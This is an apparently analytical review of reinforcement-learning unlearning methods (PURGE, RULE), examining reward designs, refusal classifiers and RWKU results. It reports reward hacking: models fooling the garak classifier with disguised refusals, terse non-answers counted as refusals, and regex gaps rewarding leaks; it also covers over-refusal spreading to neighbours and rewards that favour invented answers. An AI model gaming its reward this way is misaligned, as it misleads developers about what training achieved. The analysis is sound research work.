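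The 7-billion-parameter model behaved very differently under the same reward. Its median avoidance was only 0.183, but it leaked on half of the questions. The judge found facts about the target more often than the target's name, so some of these answers probably got past the word list by describing the person without naming them. Leakage also varied widely between targets, with the middle half of the rates between 0.14 and 0.62. In another version of the test, with five labels instead of six, median avoidance was 0.417 and leakage 0.408. The model still differed from the small models in that version, but the exact figures depend on how the judge labels answers.

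The high broad-helpfulness scores also call for caution. The original models scored about 0.96 while leaking almost every time, so the judge must have given this label to answers that also contained facts about the target. The anti-refusal reward's score of 0.95 is not much of a success, given its leakage rate of 0.45.

The rubric reward is the only one that combines high broad helpfulness with low leakage. The judge also labelled most of its answers as avoidance. The reward trains the model to talk about martial arts in general when the question is about Bruce Lee, which does avoid the question, but the label doesn't separate such an answer from "I can't help with that". A separate audit of answers sampled during the last part of training with this reward found median refusal of at most 0.031 for every model size. The large gap suggests that the two audits applied the label differently.

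The broader answers are not necessarily good. In one example that earned the full reward, the 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about Lee with remarks on taekwondo and exercise, then listed *The Last Samurai* among films featuring karate. The rubric covers usefulness, but none of its five questions directly addresses accuracy. The model could therefore learn to write plausible but inaccurate background, and the reward might not penalize it.

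### Answers that fooled the refusal classifier

Three of the four rewards depend on the garak classifier, and models found ways around it in both directions.

Under the anti-refusal reward, the two smallest models, trained without a warm start, learned to produce long passages about AI policy. When asked about Marx and the Industrial Revolution, the 1.5-billion-parameter model apologized, cited an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security", explained that political figures could be controversial, and offered to help with something else. This was clearly a refusal, but the classifier did not label it as one. Since it also contained no forbidden words, it earned close to the full reward. The judge in the later test labelled such answers correctly, and the median avoidance rate was 1.000 at both sizes.

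This is a clearer case of reward hacking than PURGE, whose reward does not discourage refusals. Balbastre and colleagues added a term to discourage them, and the models increased their score on that term while continuing to refuse.

The opposite happened to some of the 7-billion-parameter models trained with the refusal reward. When asked how Marlon Brando's method acting had influenced film, one replied only "This method is transformative." The classifier scored this as a refusal, although it wasn't one. Balbastre and colleagues found this only for some targets. The same models mentioned the target or a variant of its name in a median of 41 percent of answers, but revealed specific information in only 7 percent.

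A better classifier would probably remove these particular tricks, but it would not solve the problem with PURGE's reward, because an ordinary refusal earns the maximum without any such trick.

### Which models could learn without a warm start

Balbastre and colleagues measured the share of groups whose rewards differed, the only groups from which GRPO can learn. They stopped a run if this share averaged 5 percent or less over the first pass through the data. With eight answers per group and a reward of 0 or 1, this means that fewer than about one answer in 150 succeeded, assuming that all questions are equally hard.

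| Parameters | Word matching | Anti-refusal | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 3B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table counts the targets, out of ten, for which a run without a warm start passed this check. The smallest models sometimes refused or went off topic before training, so the word-matching, anti-refusal and refusal rewards had something to reinforce. The broader answers that the rubric rewards were rarer. The larger models nearly always answered the question about the target, and only one of their 80 runs passed. The model in that run, which had 3 billion parameters, still leaked on 98 percent of the test questions after training.

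After a warm start, all 160 runs got past the check. These included runs of the 7-billion-parameter models, even though supervised training alone had barely changed their most likely answers, which still leaked on a median of 97.5 percent of the questions. The team's test used only the most likely answer, while GRPO also samples less likely ones. The warm start ended once more than a tenth of sampled answers earned the full rubric reward. At that rate, a group of eight samples has at least a 57 percent chance of containing such an answer.

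The larger models' failure doesn't mean that PURGE always needs a warm start. The original PURGE experiments used none, and rewards still rose during training for Phi-3-Mini, which is larger than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, though Zaradoukas and colleagues did find that unlearning was harder in larger Qwen models. The settings also differed. Balbastre and colleagues penalized drift from the starting model 40 times as strongly as *Beyond Binary Rewards* did with PURGE's default settings, and their early check may have stopped runs that would have learned slowly.

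### Similar RWKU scores for opposite behaviour

Balbastre and colleagues also tested their models on the RWKU benchmark. The table shows the median change in score from the original model for runs with a warm start. A negative number is good for the forget score and bad for the neighbour score.

| Reward | Forget, 0.5B | Neighbours, 0.5B | Forget, 7B | Neighbours, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | −0.107 | −0.075 | −0.164 | −0.025 |
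| Anti-refusal | −0.085 | −0.024 | −0.194 | −0.017 |
| Rubric | −0.082 | −0.055 | −0.136 | −0.024 |
| Refusal | −0.110 | −0.041 | −0.036 | +0.013 |

At 0.5 billion parameters, all four rewards improved the forget score by about the same amount. Yet the model trained with the rubric gave useful broader information on 98 percent of the test questions, while the model trained to refuse gave none. The pattern was the same at 3 billion parameters, with larger changes in the scores. With the rubric, the forget score fell by 0.218 and the neighbour score by 0.100. With the refusal reward, they fell by 0.261 and 0.129. These scores alone would give a reader little reason to suspect that the models behaved so differently.

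The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models are even stranger. With the refusal reward, the median share of refused test questions was 100 percent, yet the RWKU forget score fell by only 0.024, compared with 0.163 with the rubric. The model must still have answered many of RWKU's questions about the target, because refusing them should have reduced its overlap with the true answers to nearly zero.

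The form of the questions is a likely explanation. The example training questions are long and open-ended, such as how Brando's acting technique influenced the film industry and how actors prepare for roles. The new test questions came from the same collection. Most RWKU questions instead ask for a missing word or a short fact, often inside an adversarial prompt. The model may have learned to refuse long questions about the target without learning to refuse short ones.

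This also limits what we can learn about over-refusal from the neighbour scores. A drop of 0.04 or 0.06 is small for a model that refuses every test question about its target, but RWKU's neighbour questions are short too, and the model still answered short questions even about the target. A proper test would use long, open-ended questions about neighbours, such as how another actor's technique influenced film. Balbastre and colleagues labelled only answers to questions about the targets, so they didn't measure whether refusals spread to such questions.

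Training on questions about neighbours would not be enough to protect them under PURGE's reward. When the target is King, a correct answer about Rowling contains no forbidden words, and neither does a refusal, so both get 1. The anti-refusal formula would do better, since it gives about 1 for an answer and 0.4 for a refusal. But it would also give about 1 to a model that credits *Harry Potter* to Ernest Hemingway, because the formula doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

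## RULE: training with boundary queries and a retain reward

RULE (Reinforcement UnLEarning) includes training questions about people other than the target and compares the model's answers with correct ones, both of which PURGE's reward lacks. Zhang and colleagues train the model in two stages. The first, which they call rejection steering, is the warm start, supervised training on refusals. The second, refusal boundary optimization, is reinforcement learning on forget queries and boundary queries together.

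### Refusals that name the target

The forget queries in the first stage are either plain questions or fill-in-the-blank sentences. The latter resemble the text a model reads during its original training. RWKU already had plain questions about its celebrities, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to turn them into fill-in-the-blank sentences. For the Harry Potter novels, GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions about each of 3,045 passages, and the team sampled 841 of them. They left out paraphrases and indirect references because they expected reinforcement learning to extend the refusals to those.

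The refusals come from TOFU's 100 ways of saying "I don't know", which GPT-4o-mini rewrote to include the target. For example, "I don't know the answer" became "I don't know the answer about Stephen King". Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to associate refusing with King, not just with uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also named the target in their refusals, but the refusals spread to almost all other questions when training included no retained questions. RULE's first stage also includes no retained questions, so the second stage has to reverse this spread.

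The second stage maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{rej}}\right)$$

in the notation of Pang and colleagues, whose own method builds on RULE. Here *r*(*x*,*y*) is the reward for answer *y* to question *x*, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, and π<sub>rej</sub> is the model as it was after the first stage. PURGE penalizes drift from the original model, but RULE penalizes drift from the refusal-trained one, which already refuses many questions about Rowling. On those questions the penalty works against the purpose of the second stage.

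The penalty is probably too small to matter much, because β is 0.01. Suppose the refusal-trained model refuses a question about Rowling 99 percent of the time. If it learns to answer every time without changing the relative probabilities of its answers, the KL divergence on that question is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. The penalty is then 0.046, while the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a refusal. The 1 percent answer rate is a bigger difficulty, because few groups contain an answer for GRPO to reinforce.

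On RWKU, the first stage takes about two minutes per target on four A100 processors, and the second takes about 28 minutes.

### Swapping the person

To make a boundary query, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a forget query and told it to substitute another well-known, real figure. It had to keep the style, sentence structure and length as close as possible to the original, and any facts had to be accurate. For example:

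- **Forget query:** What is the title of Stephen King's first published novel?
- **Boundary query:** What is the title of J.K. Rowling's first published novel?

The two questions differ only in the name. A model that refuses the first and answers the second can't be relying on the question's length, its form, or the fact that it is about a novelist. Those features let refusals spread in supervised training.

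Changing the name is not always enough. One of the paper's sample questions is where King's family settled when he was 11. Rowling's family moved when she was nine, so GPT-4o-mini would have to change the age too, or choose someone else who moved at 11. The model could easily make up a move that never happened.

Such a mistake would affect the reward, which compares the model's answer with a reference. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues print has GPT-4o-mini write both the question and the reference answer. If the model in training, usually Llama 3 8B, never knew that answer, the reward teaches it a new fact about Rowling instead of protecting what it knew. Liu and colleagues used the original model's own answer as the reference for the questions they moved between people. Doing the same here would avoid teaching new facts, but it would also preserve the original model's mistakes.

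GPT-4o-mini also selects the replacement, which must be someone well known, so the boundary set probably contains few obscure people. An operator making a model unlearn several people at once would need to exclude all of them as replacements, or the model might be rewarded for answering questions about another target.

The instructions to substitute a real figure work better for unlearning people than for unlearning books. Pang and colleagues list "How long has Snape been teaching at Hogwarts?" among the questions to refuse after unlearning the Harry Potter novels. The substitution might give a question about a professor at Oxford, which is very different from the Harry Potter questions that MUSE-Books uses to test retention. They also list a question that the model should answer normally, about the dragon Hagrid kept. Swapping in a real person could not have produced that question, so it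 seems to have come from somewhere else.

### Two rewards, one for each kind of question

For a forget query, the reward is

$$r = \lambda_f\,\mathbb{I}[\,y \text{ is a refusal}\,] + (1-\lambda_f)\,\mathbb{I}[\,y \text{ contains the target's name}\,]$$

For a boundary query, it is

$$r = \lambda_r\,\mathbb{I}[\,y \text{ is not a refusal}\,] + (1-\lambda_r)\,\mathbb{I}[\,\text{ROUGE-L}(y, y_{\text{gold}}) > \gamma\,]$$

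𝕀 equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *y*<sub>gold</sub> is the reference answer, and γ is the word overlap that an answer must exceed to count as correct. The second formula is the retain reward. Zhang and colleagues set both weights, λ<sub>f</sub> and λ<sub>r</sub>, to 0.5, so every answer earns 0, 0.5 or 1.

With these weights, three simple policies earn the following average rewards:

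| Policy | Forget query | Boundary query | Average, equal numbers of each | Average, forget queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything, naming the target | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer everything | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Refuse only the target | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Answering everything earns 0.5 on forget queries because an answer such as "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" contains King's name. Refusing everything and refusing only the target earn the same reward on forget queries alone, as they did under the King-only reward, but earn different rewards once boundary queries are added.

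Refusing only the target earns the most, but its lead over refusing everything shrinks as boundary queries become rarer. If a share *p* of the training questions are forget queries, that lead is 1 − *p*. Refusing everything earns *p* and answering everything earns 1 − *p*/2, so the two are equal when *p* is two thirds. With 80 percent forget queries, refusing everything earns 0.8 and answering everything earns only 0.6.

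Whether a collapse into refusal would count as reward hacking depends on the threshold. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, a model that refused everything would earn less than the original model, which answers nearly everything, so it would have failed to optimize the reward rather than exploited it. Above two thirds, the collapsed model would earn more than the original and probably be less useful, which is reward hacking in the stricter sense of *Correlated Proxies*. Zhang and colleagues report using 12 percent of the forget data and 8 percent of the retain data, but these are shares of two different totals, so they don't give the mix.

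Because naming King is worth half a point, an answer that names him and gives the title of his first novel earns 0.5, the same as "I don't know". GRPO doesn't reinforce one over the other, and a group containing only these two kinds of answer teaches the model nothing. This makes the first stage more important than it looks, because its refusals already name King and so earn the full 1 from the beginning.

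An answer that hedges but still reveals the fact can also earn the full reward. "I'm not certain, but Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" contains both a phrase that counts as a refusal and King's name. The reward for forget queries doesn't depend on whether the answer reveals the fact, whereas PURGE's word list might well have caught *Carrie*. If the question is "Who wrote *The Shining*?", even a sincere refusal that names King gives the answer away.

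### Half credit for a wrong answer

On a boundary query, a model that confidently names the wrong novel still earns 0.5 for not refusing, which is more than a refusal earns. But this reward discourages wrong answers more than the anti-refusal reward of Balbastre and colleagues would, because a correct answer now earns twice as much as a wrong one.

Half credit can have the same effect as full credit in GRPO. If seven of eight rollouts are refusals and one is a wrong answer, the wrong answer has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct answer would have in its place, because halving the reward also halves the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. When a group has one correct answer, one wrong answer and six refusals, the advantages are about +2.33, +0.90 and −0.54, so training still makes the wrong answer more likely. A wrong answer gets a negative advantage only when the group contains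 more correct answers than refusals.

Giving wrong answers half credit makes sense because a model that refuses nearly every question about Rowling may produce a wrong answer before a right one, and the half credit gives GRPO something to reinforce. But the reward also discourages the model from admitting ignorance. If it doesn't know when Rowling's family moved, saying so earns 0, while inventing a date earns 0.5.

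Scoring by word overlap can also reward a wrong answer more than a right one. Suppose the reference is "J.K. Rowling's first published novel was Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone", which has 12 words. The wrong answer "J.K. Rowling's first published novel was The Casual Vacancy" shares seven of them in order, for a recall of 0.58. The bare title "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" is right but shares only six, for a recall of 0.5. If γ is between these two values, the wrong answer earns 1 and the right one earns 0.5. Short reference answers would largely avoid this problem.

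Besides GRPO, Zhang and colleagues tried two algorithms that treat a group of eight wrongful refusals differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, while Reinforce++ compares it with the rewards of all answers in the batch. Suppose half of the batch is about King, half is about Rowling, and the model refuses everything. The refusals about King earn 1 and those about Rowling earn 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Ignoring the drift penalty, each refusal about Rowling has an advantage of −1 under Reinforce++, compared with 0 under GRPO.

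The model therefore learns to refuse questions about Rowling less often, even if it has never answered one, although it doesn't learn what to say instead. This should reduce over-refusal, but on RWKU, training with Reinforce++ preserved less knowledge about the neighbours than training with GRPO did.

### How the reward recognizes a refusal

Both formulas depend on whether an answer is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues check this with a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. Their pattern lists many alternatives, such as "don't know", "a mystery to me", or the word "beyond" followed at some point by "knowledge" or "scope". They report that it agrees with human annotators in over 95 percent of cases sampled from training.

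Similar methods have usually done worse in other papers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with the consensus of human annotators on 90.0 percent of answers to 450 test prompts. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a regular expression agreed with people 80.0 percent of the time and counted 50.0 percent of the answers as refusals, while people counted 35.0 percent. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of 31 refusal phrases missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

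The higher figure for RULE is plausible because the first stage teaches the model what to say when it refuses. The pattern contains several phrases from TOFU's refusals, so it mostly has to match sentences it was written for. Agreement could fall as reinforcement learning changes the model's wording. A single percentage also doesn't show whether the errors are missed refusals or informative answers counted as refusals. If most of the sampled answers were real refusals, as could happen with forget queries late in training, a pattern that often matched informative answers could still agree with people 95 percent of the time.

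The printed pattern does make that mistake. One alternative matches "not" or "yet", followed by any text at all, followed by one of a list of words that includes "sure", "certain", "information", "data" and "learn". The text in between can be any length and can run across several paragraphs. The pattern doesn't require whole words, so "learned" counts as "learn". Applying it by hand to some possible answers gives these results:

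| Question about | Answer | Matches the refusal pattern | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowling | "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone." | no | 1.0 |
| Rowling | "She did not give up, and in 1996 she learned that Bloomsbury would publish Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone." | yes | 0.5 at most |
| Rowling | "I cannot provide an answer to that." | no | 0.5 |
| King | "Stephen King was not yet famous when he learned that Doubleday would publish *Carrie*." | yes | 1.0 |

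The first answer's score in the table holds only if the answer overlaps enough with the reference. The second answer is also correct and tells the user more, but it doesn't get the half point awarded for not refusing. If its overlap with the reference is also too low, it scores 0, like a refusal. Long answers are more likely to contain "not" and one of the listed words, so the retain reward probably pushes the model toward short ones.

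Other alternatives in the pattern cause similar false matches. "Harry must find the remaining Horcruxes" counts as a refusal because the pattern includes "must find", presumably to catch advice to look the answer up elsewhere. "Sirius Black gave Harry information about his parents" also matches, because "Black" ends in "lack" and "information" comes later.

The same weakness allows leaks to be rewarded on the question about King's first novel. The last answer in the table names King and gives the title, yet it gets the same reward as a perfect refusal. Zhang and colleagues don't report that their models learned to write such answers, which would be rare at first. But GRPO would reinforce one as strongly as a real refusal whenever it appeared.

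The pattern also misses refusals. The paper gives four example sentences that the pattern should match, but two don't match the pattern as printed. "I cannot provide an answer to that" fails because the pattern includes "can't provide" but not "cannot provide". "This question is beyond my training data" fails because it contains none of the words that the pattern requires after "beyond". The code that Zhang and colleagues ran may differ from the printed version.

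If it doesn't, a model can refuse questions about Rowling in those words and still collect 0.5 each time. If it also gives ordinary named refusals about King, it averages 0.75 over equal numbers of both kinds of question, the same as answering everything. The models of Balbastre and colleagues that recited AI policy exploited a gap of this kind in a trained classifier, so replacing the pattern with one would not guarantee safety, but it would probably help. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a trained classifier agreed with people on 96.3 percent of answers, and in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* one reached 90.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for the phrase list.

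### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that RULE refuses more accurately than supervised training. It concerns the sum of two error rates:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = P(\pi \text{ answers a forget query}) + P(\pi \text{ refuses a retained question})$$

The sum runs from 0 to 2. A model that refuses everything has a risk of 1, because it makes no errors on forget queries and gets every retained question wrong. A model that answers everything also has a risk of 1.

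The theorem puts an upper limit on this risk for each method. For supervised training on refusals alone, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}_{\text{SFT}}] \le 2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n_f}} + \Delta_f + 1$$

and for RULE, with high probability, it is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{RULE}} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n_f + KmH}} + \Delta_f + \varepsilon$$

*C* measures how flexible the model is, and *n*<sub>f</sub> is the amount of forget data, so the first term falls as training data grow. Δ<sub>f</sub> accounts for forget queries that the training set doesn't cover. *K* is the number of updates, *m* the number of boundary queries and *H* the length of a rollout.

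The last term is the limit on false refusals. Supervised training includes no retained questions, so the model could refuse all of them, and the limit is 1. RULE trains on boundary queries, and its limit ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KmH*) as training goes on. Since ε eventually falls below 1, Zhang and colleagues conclude that RULE's expected risk is lower than supervised training's.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the actual risk can be well below its upper limit. If the limits were 1.4 for supervised training and 0.6 for RULE, the actual risks could still be 0.2 for supervised training and 0.5 for RULE. The comparison shows only that RULE has a better guarantee, which is what Zhang and colleagues claim when they write that it improves worst-case performance.

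Such limits are often far from the true value. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information* (2021) notes that they can even be vacuous, meaning that they exclude nothing of interest. According to *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), limits that hold for every possible distribution of data can't fully separate the distributions on which an algorithm does well from those on which it does badly, so they must predict a large error for both. The limit for supervised training, for example, is always above 1, so it doesn't exclude even a model that ignores the question and refuses at random.

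The comparison also gives the two methods different data. Supervised training can include retained questions too, as it did in most of the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. If both methods trained on the same boundary queries, the argument for replacing the 1 with something smaller would apply to both. The theorem therefore supports boundary queries more than it supports reinforcement learning.

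Even as a guarantee for RULE, the limit is incomplete because it omits the risk measured in training. The proof sketch starts from a standard result that the true risk is at most this measured risk plus a term for flexibility. Dropping the measured risk from the final formula amounts to assuming that training succeeds. With GRPO it may not, because a model that refuses every boundary query in every rollout learns nothing from those queries. Its rate of false refusals on them can stay at 1 however long training lasts, while ε keeps shrinking.

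The shrinkage is also too fast because the formula counts every token of every rollout as an observation, but a rollout gives only one piece of evidence about whether the model refuses. For example, 20 updates with 16 boundary queries each and one 50-token rollout per query produce 16,000 tokens but only 320 answers. Counting answers instead of tokens makes ε about seven times as large.

Zhang and colleagues further argue that tying the model to its refusal-trained version improves the guarantee, because it reduces the effective flexibility to

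$$C_{\mathrm{KL}} \le C \cdot e^{-\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the average divergence from that version. But this formula gives the greatest reduction to a model that has drifted furthest. A model that stays close to its refusal-trained version, as the penalty encourages, gets almost none.

A more basic problem is that the theorem is about retained questions in general, while the training data are boundary queries. A low refusal rate on questions about famous people, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to match the forget queries, doesn't guarantee a low rate on chemistry homework or recipe requests. The formula includes Δ<sub>f</sub> for forget queries that training doesn't cover, but has no matching term for retained questions. Adding one could bring back much of the 1 that RULE's limit removed.

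In practice, the gap may be smaller for distant subjects. In TOFU, unlearning did the most damage to the model's knowledge of the authors closest to the target and hardly any to its knowledge of general facts. If refusals spread the same way, a model that answers questions about Rowling will very likely answer questions about photosynthesis, and boundary queries are a harder test than most user questions.

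This argument doesn't cover questions that are closer to the target than the boundary queries are. The question "Who plays Jack Torrance in *The Shining*?" contains the title of King's novel, unlike a question about Rowling's first book. A model could learn to refuse whenever King's name or one of his titles appears. It would earn the full reward on every forget query and could earn it on every boundary query about another author, but it would still refuse the question about the film.

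## What RULE's experiments show with and without boundary queries

Many of RWKU's neighbour questions are closer to the target than RULE's boundary queries, so they test whether the training also protects kinds of question it doesn't include. Zhang and colleagues ran RULE on Llama 3 8B and measured the percentage of word overlap with the true answers. With GRPO, forget quality fell from 76.9 to 27.7 (lower is better) and retain quality fell from 87.6 to 73.7 (higher is better).

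The experiments compared RULE with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. They tested each of these three methods without retain data, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for drifting from the original model on that set. The table includes the best of these nine baselines on each score.

| Method | Forget quality | Naturalness | Retain quality |
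|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 68.8 | 27.0 | 81.4 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO, no retain data | 40.1 | 30.5 | 76.5 |
| RULE, warm start only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE with PPO | 27.4 | 86.0 | 73.9 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 81.6 | 64.2 |

After reinforcement learning, every version of RULE forgot more than all nine baselines and also retained less than all nine.

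The abstract claims gains of up to 17.5 percent in forget quality and 16.3 percent in naturalness. These are differences in points, and they come from different versions of RULE. Reinforce++ led SimNPO by 17.5 points in forget quality but had by far the worst retention of the three versions. GRPO led NPO by 16.3 points in naturalness, but its lead in forgetting was only 12.4 points. The abstract of the conference version changes 17.5 to 17.4.

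RULE's advantage also depends on the type of prompt. On adversarial prompts about the target, GRPO's overlap was 38.3, slightly worse than the 35.3 that NPO reached without retain data. GRPO did much better on plain questions (16.8 compared with 39.0) and fill-in-the-blank sentences (28.0 compared with 46.6). Part of that lead may come from the measure, since refusals tend to score lower on it than false answers do.

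RULE needed much less data than most of the baselines. All nine baselines used the whole forget set, and the six that trained with retain data also used the whole retain set. RULE used 12.1 percent of the forget tokens and boundary queries equal in size to 8.03 percent of the retain tokens. These percentages presumably leave out the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning, so they measure how much data an operator has to collect, not how much computation training takes.

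The results for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, add little evidence. In the June 2025 version of the paper, all 56 scores for the original model, six baselines and the warm-started model are identical to those for Llama 3. Two different models are unlikely to agree to the last decimal, so someone probably copied the rows. Only RULE's scores differ, at 33.9 for forgetting and 68.9 for retention, both worse than with Llama 3. Pang and colleagues later printed the same Llama 3 scores for RULE and its baselines, so their paper doesn't independently confirm them.

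RULE's best result was on MUSE-Books, where Llama 2 7B had to unlearn the Harry Potter novels. Overlap fell from 58.4 to 0.0 when the model continued passages from the novels, and from 63.9 to 0.9 when it answered questions about them. Retain quality rose slightly, from 55.2 to 55.6. Gradient ascent and SimNPO without retain data scored 0.0 on both forgetting tests, but their retain quality was also 0.0. Among the baselines that kept at least the original retain quality, SimNPO with retain training came closest to RULE, with forget scores of 0.6 and 23.4. RULE's result may not be stable, because Pang and colleagues measured a retain quality of 46.3 when they reran it.

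### How the naturalness rating works

Naturalness gives some idea of what the answers looked like, which word overlap does not. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate each answer about the target from 1 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness, then converted the three ratings to percentages and averaged them.

The instructions define a helpful answer as one that meets the user's likely need without leaking information about the target. They give "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King" as the example of an answer that scores 5, and "I don't know" as an example of one that scores 1. Naming the target therefore seems to raise the score, which favors RULE because its warm start puts the name into every refusal.

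The rating also counts forgetting a second time. The original model scored 26.4 for helpfulness, mostly because it answered the questions, while RULE with GRPO scored 71.9. Readability rose by 5.6 points and truthfulness by 4.2. So most of the improvement over the original model comes from withholding the answer, with little change in how natural the language is.

The truthfulness scores are stranger. When asked where King's family settled when he was 11, the model trained with RULE replied "I'm not familiar with Stephen King", which earned 5 out of 5. But the original model had answered the question, and the refusal names King. A refusal stating that the model was withholding the answer would be more honest. The original model's answer, "Durham, New Hampshire", also earned 5, although the family settled in Durham, Maine. A SimNPO model that put them in "CONSEQUENTIAL, MASSACHUSETT" earned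 3.

Readability scores separate the methods on RWKU but barely separate the baselines on MUSE-Books. On RWKU, gradient ascent averaged 45.8 and answered the question about King's family with the single German word "Antwort". On MUSE-Books, all nine baselines scored between 93.8 and 95.2, including gradient ascent, even though its continuations had no overlap with the novels. Fluent English would nearly always share at least a "the" or an "and" with a long passage, so either those continuations were not fluent or the scores don't describe them. RULE's overlap was also exactly 0.0, though the evaluation may have counted refusals as zero.

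### Replacing the boundary queries

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the boundary queries matter by replacing them with questions from another target's forget set. They also tried two ways of doing without the warm start.

| Version of RULE with GRPO | Forget quality | Naturalness | Retain quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| Boundary queries replaced | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |
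| No warm start | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Instruction instead of warm start | 44.2 | 66.9 | 65.5 |

Replacing the boundary queries lowered retain quality by 50 points. The model then barely distinguished the target from its neighbours, keeping 26 percent of its original overlap on the target and 27 percent on the neighbours, compared with 36 and 84 percent under the full method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that boundary queries prevent the model from "collapsing into universal refusal".

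But the paper is unclear about whether training rewarded this model for refusing the replacements or for answering them. One passage calls them "unrelated rejection targets", which suggests refusing. Another says the model was supposed to retain the other target's information, which suggests answering.

Suppose the target was King and the replacement questions were about Bruce Lee. If training rewarded the model for refusing the questions about Lee, then the model was trained to refuse questions about other people. Low retain quality would be no surprise, and it would not show what happens when boundary queries are simply missing. If training rewarded the model for answering them, low retain quality would be much more surprising, because questions about Lee are already close to boundary queries. They ask for facts about another celebrity and differ mainly in that GPT-4o-mini didn't match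 them to the questions about King. A collapse in retain quality would then mean that close matching is essential.

The naturalness score of 25.4 casts doubt on whether the model was merely refusing. RULE's refusals normally earn high ratings, as "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" did. Even with the lowest marks for helpfulness and truthfulness, a model that gave fully readable refusals should average about 47 if the percentages start at 20 for a mark of 1, or 33 if they start at 0. The lower score therefore implies that many of the answers were hard to read, which would also reduce retain quality whether or not the model refused anything. Zhang and colleagues print no sample answers from this run in the June 2025 version, so "universal refusal" is a guess, and the answers may have been mostly gibberish.

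The reward may explain this. On a forget query, the model earns the full reward if its answer matches the refusal pattern and contains the target's name. "Not sure Stephen King not sure Stephen King" meets both conditions, and the reward doesn't require a proper sentence. The only safeguard against such output is a small penalty for drifting from the warm-started model. On ordinary boundary queries, half the reward is for overlap with a real answer, which encourages the model to keep producing normal text. These queries may therefore have helped in this experiment partly by keeping the language intact, and only partly by preventing over-refusal.

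A mismatch in the data could also explain this result. If the program treated the replacements as boundary queries but compared the answers with refusals, a real answer would earn half the reward for not being a refusal, and an ordinary refusal would earn the other half for overlapping with the reference text. Text would earn the full reward if it closely resembled a refusal but didn't match the pattern used to detect refusals. This is speculation, but it would fit both descriptions of the experiment and the unreadable answers.

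Results from other groups suggest that leaving out boundary queries doesn't have to do this much damage. Balbastre and colleagues rewarded 3-billion-parameter models only for refusing questions about the target, and those models lost about 13 points on RWKU's neighbour questions, compared with 64 points here. The comparison is rough because their warm start taught broader answers instead of refusals and their training questions were longer. Still, the smaller loss makes it more likely that the replacement questions themselves caused some of the damage here.

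The published ablation can't rule out the possibility that any questions with a reward for answering would work as well as boundary queries. A cleaner experiment would train one model on forget queries alone, a second on forget queries plus correctly answered questions about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis, and a third on forget queries plus boundary queries, then count each model's refusals on the neighbour questions. If the second model did as well as the third, there would be no need to match the added questions to the forget queries.

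### Leaving out the warm start

Without a warm start, RULE barely changed the model. Compared with the original, forget quality improved by 5.5 points and retain quality fell by 2.4. This is expected from GRPO when the model almost never refuses. In a group without refusals, the rewards for a question about King differ only by whether the answer names him, so training pushes the model toward mentioning his name. RULE also makes only 20 updates per target on RWKU, which leaves little time for rare refusals to appear and become more common.

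This run used boundary queries throughout and has the best retain quality of any version of RULE. But the result is hardly evidence that boundary queries work, since the model made few refusals that could have spread.

In the other run, Zhang and colleagues instructed the original model to refuse questions about the target and answer everything else normally. They included this instruction when they first sampled answers and removed it for the rest of reinforcement learning. The model forgot more than it did without any warm start, but it did worse than the full method on both measures. Its retain quality was 65.5, lower than that of any of the nine baselines, even though this run also included boundary queries.

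Zhang and colleagues suggest that once the instruction was gone, the model couldn't connect the refusals with a lasting reason to refuse. That might explain why it refused too few questions about the target, but it doesn't obviously explain the 22-point loss on the neighbours. Boundary queries and a retain reward were not enough by themselves to prevent that loss, whatever its cause.

### A smaller loss, but no recovery

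The warm start teaches the model only to refuse, and the second stage is supposed to limit those refusals to the target. Zhang and colleagues call the boundary set "essential to shaping a precise refusal boundary and avoiding collateral damage". But retain quality fell between the warm start and the end of training, although it should have risen if the second stage worked by reversing wrongful refusals.

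| Stage | Forget quality | Neighbours, fill-in-the-blank | Neighbours, questions | Retain quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
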